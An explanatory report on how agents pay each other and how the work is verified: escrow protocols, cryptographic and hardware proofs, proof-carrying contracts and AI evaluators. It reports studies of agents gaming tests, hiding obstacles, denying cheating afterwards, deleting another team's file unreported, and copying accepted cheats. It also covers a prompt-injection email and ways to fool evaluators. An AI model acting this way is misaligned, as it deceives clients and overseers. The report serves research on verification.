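*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) puts payment before checking. The provider puts up a deposit and is normally paid on delivery. Anyone can then challenge the work during a fixed period by putting up a stake. Depending on the contract, the challenger might rerun a computation, show that a technical proof is invalid or take the case to a jury. If the challenge succeeds, the provider loses its deposit. The challenger gets its costs back and a small reward, and the rest of the deposit goes to neither party.

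This is fast, and nobody has to pay for a check when the work isn't in doubt. But under the draft, a successful challenge reverses only payments that the provider hasn't yet spent. A provider that moves the $100 immediately risks only its deposit, D. The condition for deterring the shortcut then becomes

(q − f) × D ≥ 50,

where q and f are now the chances of a successful challenge to bad work and to good work. With q at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the provider needs a deposit of $62.50, whereas ordinary escrow wouldn't need one. The client could also lose its $100 despite winning the challenge, because the draft doesn't give it the rest of the deposit.

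PACT's auction makes the size of the deposit even more important. The lowest bidder normally wins and receives the second-lowest price, which removes the usual reason to bid above one's true cost. But a provider that plans to take the shortcut would spend only $10, so it can underbid an honest provider that would spend $60. If the deposit is too small, the auction will tend to select dishonest providers.

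| Protocol | What it requires before payment | If nobody gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A signed payment | Doesn't use verdicts |
| AP2 | Proof of the owner's permission | Doesn't use verdicts |
| Virtuals' ACP | An evaluator's approval | The provider has no documented alternative |
| ERC-8183 | Approval from one address | The client can get a refund after the deadline |
| VCAP | A verifier's signed pass | The money stays in escrow until a human decides |
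| PACT | Delivery of the work | The provider keeps the money |

### How much agents really use these protocols

x402 has recorded hundreds of millions of payments, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, show that this total can't be used to measure adoption. The facilitator covers the transaction fees, and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. Anyone who wants the numbers to look impressive can therefore send money between their own accounts at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues instead trace who actually paid and sort the payments by what the records can prove.

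ERC-8183 appears to be at a much earlier stage. By June 2026, a developer in the *ERC-8183* thread had welcomed the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of". That developer's own project still ran on a test network, where the money has no value.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of jobs that independent agents have completed and paid for, and public records make such a count difficult. Sun and colleagues examined 219 feedback documents about agents registered under ERC-8004, a related standard for reputation records. None contained a job number in the fields they searched. Only two included structured payment details, and neither had a fingerprint of the work the money was supposed to pay for.

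## Proving what software ran and what it did

Under ERC-8183, the escrow program pays when an evaluator signs an approval, whether or not the evaluator looked at the work. Several techniques could partly replace reliance on that signature with evidence others can check. They range from signed logs, which add almost no overhead, to cryptographic proofs, which can take hundreds of times longer to produce than the work itself.

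Most of this evidence is about which program ran, on what input and with what output, but the client in the labelling job cares about whether the labels are right.

Proof of execution would still help, because it could stop the provider from secretly running the small, cheap model. The contract could then pay for running the agreed program, and an honest provider wouldn't lose its $100 if the batch was unusually hard. The client would instead bear the risk that the agreed program labels its messages badly.

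### Signed logs and receipts

The simplest evidence is a log that the provider's software writes as it works. The software signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so later changes to the log can be detected. But a provider that ran a cheap model can still sign an entry that names an expensive one.

A receipt from a third party is stronger evidence than one from the provider. If the provider buys its labels from a model company, that company can sign a statement containing the model's name, a hash of the messages and a hash of the labels. The client can then check the delivered file against the hash of the labels. Without that hash, the provider could attach a genuine receipt to a different file.

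The client then has to trust the model company, which could also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The client has to make sure the provider doesn't own the model company.

### Web pages as evidence

Most websites use TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, which assures a visitor that an answer came from the right server. The visitor can't use TLS to prove this to anyone else, because both ends of the connection share the same secret keys, so the visitor could have made up the answer and encrypted it. Most websites also don't sign their answers in a form that a visitor can show to others.

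Town Crier, a research system from 2016, runs the program that visits a website inside secure hardware, which signs what it receives. TLSNotary and a related system, DECO, split the visitor's session keys between the visitor and a second party, so the visitor can't forge the website's response alone. Afterwards, the visitor can reveal part of the page and keep the rest private.

With TLSNotary, the provider could show that a model company's server received the 10,000 messages and returned these labels, even if the company doesn't issue receipts. This takes more work than a signed log because a second party, called a notary, takes part in every session. The client must trust the notary not to collude with the provider. It must also trust the website to be accurate, since a courier's authentic page could read "delivered" even if the courier left the parcel at the wrong house.

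### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens there. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed hash is called an attestation. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program named in the contract.

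For the labelling job, the attestation must also cover the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Otherwise, the provider could run the agreed program with the cheap model's weights. The program must also sign the finished labels inside the protected area to tie them to that run.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this method as fast. It cites a fine-tuning system that saves fingerprints of intermediate results and later reruns a sample in secure hardware, which adds 11% to 36% overhead to training.

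A client relying on secure hardware has to trust the manufacturer and the software that protects the hardware's secure area. Researchers have also defeated these protections by gaining physical access to the hardware, which is a concern when the provider owns the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The provider could prove that a particular model turned these messages into these labels while keeping the model's weights secret. The client would rely on cryptography instead of a chip manufacturer.

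The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations in whole-number arithmetic, with an unknown for every intermediate value. The proof shows that the provider knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment.

The client can check that a language model's calculation was done correctly without repeating it. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms need about 30. In each round, the client sends a random number to the prover, the party that did the calculation, and the prover answers with a simple polynomial that must be consistent with its earlier answers. If the prover starts with a false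 sum, the client will almost certainly detect it.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. The table shows reported proving times for five systems: ZKTorch, DeepProve, zkLLM, zkAgent and one from the company Attestable. The ZKTorch figure comes from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model produced an answer, and the others come from Xia and colleagues' survey. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

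| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| DeepProve | 0.27 billion | 0.69–0.94 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, about 0.12 billion | 0.30 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds |

Published estimates of proving time for the same system can differ greatly. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, based on a separate 803-second proof for each new token. Newer systems, including DeepProve and zkAgent, avoid the need for separate proofs by proving a whole generated answer at once.

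Xia and colleagues also ran zkLLM themselves. With 2,048 tokens, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 times as long as running it, and with 1,024 tokens it took 341 times as long. At the 2,048-token rate, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

The labelling job suits these systems fairly well, because the model reads a lot of text and writes only a short label. Suppose each message and its label take 200 tokens, or two million in all, and a suitable processor costs $2 an hour. Proving the whole job on one processor would take about nine days and cost about $435 at zkLLM's rate, or take under 11 hours and cost about $21 at Attestable's. The deal creates $50 of value, so the zkLLM proof would cost far more than that, while the Attestable proof would leave about $29.

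The provider could also prove only a sample. It would first commit to all its labels and calculations, and the client would then pick 50 messages at random. Proving those would cost about $2.20 at zkLLM's rate. If the provider had used the cheap model for one message in ten, the sample would include at least one of those messages 99.5% of the time. Xia and colleagues suggest committing first and proving later, but list the overhead of committing constantly and the choice of sampling rates as open questions.

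A check can take less computation if it reveals only part of the model's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values but then reveals only those along a path through the network, so the check can miss errors elsewhere. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps full proofs but makes a separate one for each layer, so that many machines can work in parallel. This shortens the wait but still requires paying for all the machines.

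A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the provider ran a large model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can keep the declared number of parameters but choose weights that reduce most of the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the equations hold. The client can rule this out by naming a model whose weights are public and checking the commitment against them.

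If the weights are secret, the client needs some evidence of the model's quality. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on examples chosen by an auditor, using the same measure the model was trained on. For 512 tokens, proving the operations that the method covers took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The client could use this method to test a secret model on messages whose correct labels are already known, then ask for proof that the same model labelled the rest. The score would only predict how well the model does on those other messages.

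### Running the work again

A more direct method is for someone else to run the same program on the same input and compare the results. But rerunning the whole labelling job would cost more than the value the deal creates, and if the results differ, a simple escrow program can't run a language model to find out which is right.

Truebit, a 2017 proposal for checking large computations on Ethereum, lets a referee settle a disagreement about a result by running only one step. Suppose the computation has a million steps, and the provider and a challenger agree on the starting point but not on the result. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the program's state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part in this way, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left. The referee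 runs that step and sees who is wrong.

Verde, a 2025 system, applies this idea to machine learning. The parties narrow their disagreement to one operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee then computes. Xia and colleagues note that this approach needs only one honest provider among those running the job. But somebody has to keep rerunning jobs, and checkers may stop if they never find anything wrong.

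Language models are also difficult to verify because two honest runs can give different results. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

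Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The order of addition can affect the result, and it can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the processor is handling at once. The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Even when the words match, slightly different intermediate values produce completely different hashes, so the referee could judge a step wrong when nobody has cheated.

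One solution to small numerical differences between machines is to make every machine add in the same order, as Verde does, but this can slow the machines down. The other is to accept small differences, for example by comparing approximate fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. This takes little compute but gives only statistical evidence. The allowed difference has to be large enough for honest runs to pass and small enough to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. This is hardest when the substitute is a compressed version of the agreed model, which behaves almost identically.

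Labels are easier to compare than long answers because each comes from a fixed list and changes between runs only when two labels are nearly tied. The client could rerun 50 messages for about 30 cents and allow for a few disagreements. But it would need access to the provider's model, and the rerun would repeat that model's mistakes. If all 50 labels matched, that would show that the agreed model ran, but the model could still have mislabeled every Portuguese message.

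### TessPay's verify-then-pay design

*TessPay* combines several of these methods in one payment system. The client's money stays in escrow until the system has assembled a "Proof of Task Execution". Each agent's contract lists in advance the evidence the proof must include, such as an order receipt for a purchase.

For the labelling job, the process would be roughly as follows.

1. The client's agent records what the client wants, what it is buying and how much it may pay.
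2. The system issues a token that authorizes this job only and locks the $100 in escrow. The token contains a hash of details such as the working agent's instructions and tool settings, which would reveal a later change.
3. While the provider works, TLSNotary receipts record the assignment of the job, the calls to the AI model and the calls to other tools.
4. A group of validators checks these receipts. The system combines them with the token and a hardware attestation, and publishes a fingerprint of the whole bundle on a blockchain.
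5. The escrow program checks the fingerprint and pays the provider. If verification fails or time runs out, the client gets a refund.

The amount of checking depends on the price. Below $10, the system may rely on the token and a simple receipt, because a full TLSNotary session would cost too much. Between $10 and $1,000, it requires the full process. Above $1,000, it requires several notaries or additional evidence from secure hardware, and waits longer before treating the payment as final.

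*TessPay* reports no measurements of cost, speed or errors, so it's unclear whether the full process would be affordable for a $100 job. The escrow program receives only the fingerprint, so both sides depend on the validators and the service that assembles the evidence.

For the labelling job, that evidence could show that the provider sent the messages to a particular model and received these labels, but not that the labels are right. The designers recognize part of this problem and plan to add AI models that judge whether a result meets the client's request, since yes-or-no proofs can miss "lazy" or "hallucinated" work.

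They also present secure hardware as a defence against prompt injection, which seems too optimistic. An instruction hidden in a customer's message reaches the agent as ordinary input and doesn't change the program, so the attestation would still be valid if the agent obeyed the instruction.

### Contracts that require a proof for every action

The methods described so far produce evidence about work an agent has already done. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose checking each action before it happens. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its tools and holds the escrow. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract. If the proof is wrong or missing, the Airlock doesn't run the tool.

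The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is usually easy, so the agent or another AI system finds the proof. The Airlock doesn't depend on how the agent reasons or whether it is honest.

Write C(s) if state s satisfies the contract's terms, and D(i, s, s′) if, according to the tool's description, using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. It must prove that, for every state s that fits this view and satisfies C,

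∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ [D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)].

The first half requires the tool's description to allow at least one outcome. The second half requires every outcome it allows to satisfy the contract, including outcomes that depend on facts the agent can't see. Without the first half, an action the description doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check.

Finding a proof takes time, and the world can change in the meantime, so the proof has to remain valid through a set number of the Airlock's own control steps. It expires after that.

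### A trip for €2,000

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Spending on the trip must never exceed €2,000, including fees. Every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and only the consulate may receive the passport. The agency's €300 fee is separate from the travel budget and sits in escrow. The Airlock pays it once bookings for all three nights are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

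A formula can't rate hotels, so the two sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt. The model rates each hotel from its photos and reviews, and the contract treats that rating as true.

In the example, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same answer, because the Airlock has recorded the first one. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night there for €900.

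Next, the agent reads an email asking it to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to obey but can't prove the recipient is the consulate, so the Airlock blocks the action without having to recognize the email as an attack. The agent also tries to collect the €300 while the visa is still pending, and fails. Once it has the visa and all three bookings, it proves it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

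The designers prefer proofs to fixed rules because a fixed rule can block spending that the budget allows. If b is the amount already committed, the agent can book a room for up to q euros when b + q ≤ 2,000. A limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would block a three-night trip that costs €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the other two, a total of €1,900.

### What the proofs guarantee

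Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold from its start until it closes, whatever the agent tries. If the contract pays out, the agent had met the goal when payment began. If it has a deadline, either payment or the closing procedure begins by then. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean. The table lists the main assumptions these guarantees depend on, with examples of how they could fail.

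| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | A software bug lets a false proof through |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent gets the payment password and pays a hotel directly |
| Each tool's description covers everything the tool can do | A booking tool makes two bookings when its description allows one |
| The Airlock's records match the world | A hotel confirms a room and then gives it to someone else |
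| The terms capture what the parties want | Every booking follows the rules, but the hotel is in the wrong city |

The parties use hardware attestation to check that the Airlock is genuine, so the system also has the weaknesses of secure hardware.

For the budget, the link between the records and the world has two parts. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it reserves the full amount, because the hotel could charge the account immediately. For each payment,

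amount charged ≤ limit on the instruction ≤ amount reserved.

If each charge stays within the amount reserved for it and the reservations total no more than €2,000, the charges can't exceed €2,000. The Airlock can ensure that the reservations stay within €2,000 by keeping control of the payment account and the list of reservations. Keeping each charge within its reservation depends on the payment company, which must never let a hotel charge more than the reserved amount.

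The hotel bookings depend even more on outsiders. The Airlock can check that a confirmation really came from the booking service and record it correctly, but not that the hotel is holding the room. If the service confirms a room that doesn't exist or that the hotel has given to another guest, the agent can still prove that its records meet the goal and collect the €300. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance who is responsible for each such assumption, and mention deposits and insurance as possible ways to cover losses.

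The hotel ratings have a similar weakness. The Airlock can prove that the agreed model gave the Hotel Aurora an 8, but not that the family will like it. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model, and that rating would count as true under the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet tested how well the system works in practice. They say a test should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether the total cost is acceptable. It should also count completed tasks, since a system that blocked every action would never break a contract.

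### The labelling job in the Airlock

The parties could use the same kind of contract for the labelling job. The goal might be that every message has a label and that an agreed AI model has checked 50 labels, chosen at random after delivery, and found no more than five mistakes. Once the records show this, the provider can prove it and collect the $100.

This would solve some of the problems with ordinary escrow. The client couldn't keep good labels and refuse to pay, and the provider could start the check itself instead of waiting for an evaluator. A test of the labels doesn't measure customers' privacy, but the contract could also protect that by requiring the provider to prove that each message goes only to approved recipients. If the provider's agent runs on another company's servers, that company would see the messages too, so the client would have to approve it as a recipient.

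The proof wouldn't make the checking model any more accurate, so the Airlock would still pay for any bad labels that the model passes.

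## Judging the quality of work with tests and AI evaluators

Much of the work that agents might sell each other can't be mathematically proven to be good, such as whether a translation reads well or a customer's message is a complaint. Someone has to judge the work, so the contract depends on how often they accept bad work and how often they reject good work.

An evaluator can examine the finished work, a log of what the provider's agent did, or the provider's own account of the job. In the labelling job, these would be the file with 10,000 rows, a list of the agent's model calls and commands, and a message such as "all labels checked". If the provider used the cheap model, a genuine log would show it directly, but the file would show it only through wrong labels, and the message only if the provider admitted it.

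| Method | What it usually examines | How it accepts bad work | How it rejects good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The finished work | The provider tailors the work to the tests | A test expects the wrong answer |
| Hidden spot checks | A sample of the finished work | The errors fall outside the sample | The answer key is wrong, or the sample is unlucky |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | The finished work | The work meets every item but is poor overall | The work is good in a way the list didn't foresee |
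| One AI evaluator | The finished work, sometimes the log | It misses errors that it would make itself | It misreads the work or the terms |
| Panel of AI evaluators | The same | Most members share a blind spot | Most members share a misreading |
| AI evaluator with tools | The work, the log and its own test results | It skips part of the check | Its tools fail and it blames the work |
| Human review | The work, sometimes next to a reference | The reviewer lacks time or expertise | The reviewer's taste differs from the client's |

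### Visible tests and hidden ones

An automated test runs a program on set inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This is cheap and applies the same standard to every provider. But a provider that can see the tests can write code that checks for those inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a passing score.

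*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. The agents could edit everything in the folder, so they could copy the expected answers into their code or rewrite the script to pass any code. They didn't know that the researchers had held back a random 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten.

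The researchers compared three ways to catch cheating: the hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an AI judge. Measured against human review, the AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

Hidden tests may be more useful to a client than this suggests. Gabor and colleagues wanted to identify cheating, and a program that fails a hidden test may just contain an honest bug. A client deciding whether to pay doesn't need to know whether the agent cheated, because the program is faulty either way.

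A client can also plant a shortcut that leaves a trace. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) warn that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Their paper's benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds detectable hacks into the tasks. In the labelling job, the client could include a file of old labels marked "do not use", with a few distinctive mistakes. If the same mistakes turned up in the delivered file, the client would know that those labels came from the old one.

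Tests can't cover qualities like tone or clarity. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes combining coded checks with an AI model that grades what those checks can't, using a rubric. Work passes only if it satisfies both. This catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. If the coded checks wrongly reject 5% of good work and the AI grader independently rejects 10%, together they reject 14.5%.

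Song also allows a verdict of "indeterminate" and distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. An evaluator that can't open the provider's file should report that failure rather than missing labels.

### How often agents game the check

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. One measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

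The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The work would have passed a test that measured only free space.

The margins of error are wide. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

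Cheating can distort even a test that looks strict. In one kind of cybersecurity exercise, an agent has to find a secret string, and the test checks only whether the string is right. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 41.5% of runs passed but only 26.1% solved the task without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

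Telling the models not to cheat helped. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a ban increased cheating in four models. A client should probably include such a ban in its task description, but can't rely on it to prevent cheating.

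The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, each over 475 runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), citing the evaluation group METR, gives a far higher rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to game the check in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

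Cheating rates vary so much between tasks that a client can't look up one number for a model and apply it to its own job. The rates were also measured on agents that nobody had told to cheat. A provider that wants to save $50 on the labelling job can set up its agent to take the shortcut every time.

### What agents leave out of their own accounts

The provider's own summary of its work is the easiest evidence for an evaluator to read, but it is weak evidence, even when nobody has told the agent to lie. The Next Web reports that most of the models in the AISI study wouldn't admit to cheating when the testers asked them about it afterwards.

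Agents also leave out difficulties they ran into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

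GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, so a model that rarely cheats may still give an incomplete account of its work. In the labelling job, such an agent might guess the labels of 400 messages it couldn't open, then report that the file is finished. The client would see 10,000 filled rows and no sign of a problem.

The contract can make this worse. If the provider gets $100 for a complete file and nothing for an incomplete one, reporting the 400 unreadable messages costs it the whole payment. The client could instead let the provider return unreadable messages without labels and deduct one cent for each, so an honest report would cost the provider only $4.

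A log can show some things that the summary and the finished work don't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a verification step. An agent that skips the step may still get the right answer, in which case the finished work would look the same. An evaluator that reads the log can see that the step is missing, provided the agent couldn't edit the log.

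### How an accepted cheat spreads

A verdict affects how other agents work when they can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this effect with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a test that expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs, so they could pass only by breaking the rules. The instructions also told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

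Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated even with no example of cheating in the record. 30 of 68 did so when their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. A contract that makes payment conditional on the outcome always includes a similar sentence, because it has to state what the provider will be paid for.

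Vaid then replaced the automatic verdict with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Almost all of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record saw it marked as rejected, but 59 of the 172 still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test.

The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record also stated that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

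In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the effect didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

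The agents weren't working for money, and the test was faulty, so they couldn't pass it honestly. Providers that can pass honestly have less reason to copy a cheat. But marketplaces sometimes set faulty tests, and a public archive of past jobs would show every provider which cheats had worked. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A marketplace could also publish its verdicts without the work, but outsiders would find it harder to check the evaluator.

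### AI evaluators compared with people

In most of these studies, an AI evaluator judges whether an agent cheated. This is often easier than judging whether the work is good, because cheating can be obvious from the code, such as when a program lists the expected answers to a test.

Researchers have had to correct their AI evaluators. AISI uses an AI monitor that reads all of an agent's reasoning and actions. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false accusations, then tested it on cheats that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They still treat the cheating rates they measure as lower bounds.

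Vaid used a program to flag suspicious code, then had AI readers check the flagged submissions without telling them which experimental condition each came from. In the first experiment, the readers confirmed 78% of the flags. After Vaid revised the program, they confirmed at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. If a client had refused to pay whenever the first version flagged a submission, more than a fifth of the refusals would have been to providers that hadn't cheated.

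### Why people grade freelance projects

Larger jobs are harder to judge. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost $633. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and people then compared each agent's result with the professional's.

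The graders had to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. They had to score it on a three-point scale and justify each score in writing. The three scores were: worse than the professional's work and not acceptable, equally good and acceptable, or better overall.

Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but these often failed to capture whether the job was done. A design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The researchers also concluded that automated evaluators couldn't yet grade the projects, because a grader might have to learn about an unfamiliar subject, operate complex software and study images or video at length.

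Human graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Two graders who each approved 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost everything. If the agreement figure covers the same kind of work, it is weak evidence that people can reliably recognize a good result.

Human review makes more sense for these projects than for the labelling job. An hour of a professional's time costs about $22 at the average rate in the index. That is a small part of a $633 project, but more than twice the $10 the client gains from a completed labelling job.

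### Putting measured errors into the contract

At the labelling job's price, the evaluator's rejection rate for bad work (q) must be at least 2.25 times its rejection rate for good work (f). Kouremetis's audit gives rough values of q and f for an automated test. In the audit, 73.9% of runs didn't solve the task honestly, and 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. The test therefore accepted about 21% of the bad runs, so q is about 0.79. It always accepts a correct flag, so f is close to 0.

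With these figures, the provider needs about $63 at stake to deter the shortcut, so the $100 price easily satisfies the condition. However, many of the bad runs came from agents that simply failed. A provider that set out to cheat would probably pass more often, which would lower q.

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment did better, with a q of about 0.994. The paper doesn't report f, the rate at which the reviewer rejected honest code. With a q this high, the contract would still work if f were as high as 0.40, the point at which an honest provider would start to lose money even without a deposit.

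The cheats that this reviewer rejected were written to pass a faulty test, not to get past the reviewer. A provider can write its work to sway an AI evaluator, whatever the quality of that work. It may also be able to try many versions on a copy of the evaluator and deliver only one that passes. If each version had an independent 0.6% chance of passing, about half of providers would find one within 120 tries, which lowers q to 0.5. After 400 tries, q would be about 0.1, and the contract would work only if the evaluator rejected fewer than one good file in 20.

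In practice, the versions would probably be similar, so the provider might need more tries than this, or might find one weakness it can exploit every time. The client can make rehearsal harder by keeping the evaluator private, changing it between jobs and limiting how often a provider can submit.

The labelling contract can also fail if the agent and the evaluator use the same model. Suppose the evaluator checks ten labels by running the cheap model on those messages, and rejects the file if any label differs. If the model gives consistent answers, its labels will match every label in a file it produced, so q is 0. But it gets a fifth of labels wrong, so the evaluator has an 89% chance of rejecting a perfect file. The contract would then reward the shortcut over careful work, and no deposit could fix that.

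A larger panel doesn't help if its members make the same mistakes. Three evaluators that each misjudge 10% of files would misjudge 2.8% by majority vote if their errors were independent. If they all run on one model and make identical errors, the majority vote is also wrong on 10%.

An evaluator might also favour work by its own model or a closely related one. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer and the agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the reviewer rejected almost all the code that used a forbidden trick. It would have more trouble with an honest mistake, such as a wrong label, because an evaluator that makes the same mistake will accept the work. Sharing a model is therefore a bigger risk when the evaluator has to know the right answer than when it has to spot a broken rule.

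### Whether evaluators will keep up

There is some support for the common reply that evaluators will improve along with the models they judge. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a client can upgrade its evaluator as soon as a better model comes out. Some newer models also cheat less. For example, Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker is about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

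But providers can use the better models too, and the contract depends on how well the evaluator can tell their good work from their bad work. As agents improve, fewer of their failures are obvious. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. An evaluator that rejected every project would have judged 97.5% of the best agent's work correctly in 2025, but would now judge only about 59% of Claude Fable 5.2's work correctly.

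Greater ability also doesn't guarantee honest work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI thinks training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI's newer models were better at professional work but left more obstacles unmentioned in two tests.

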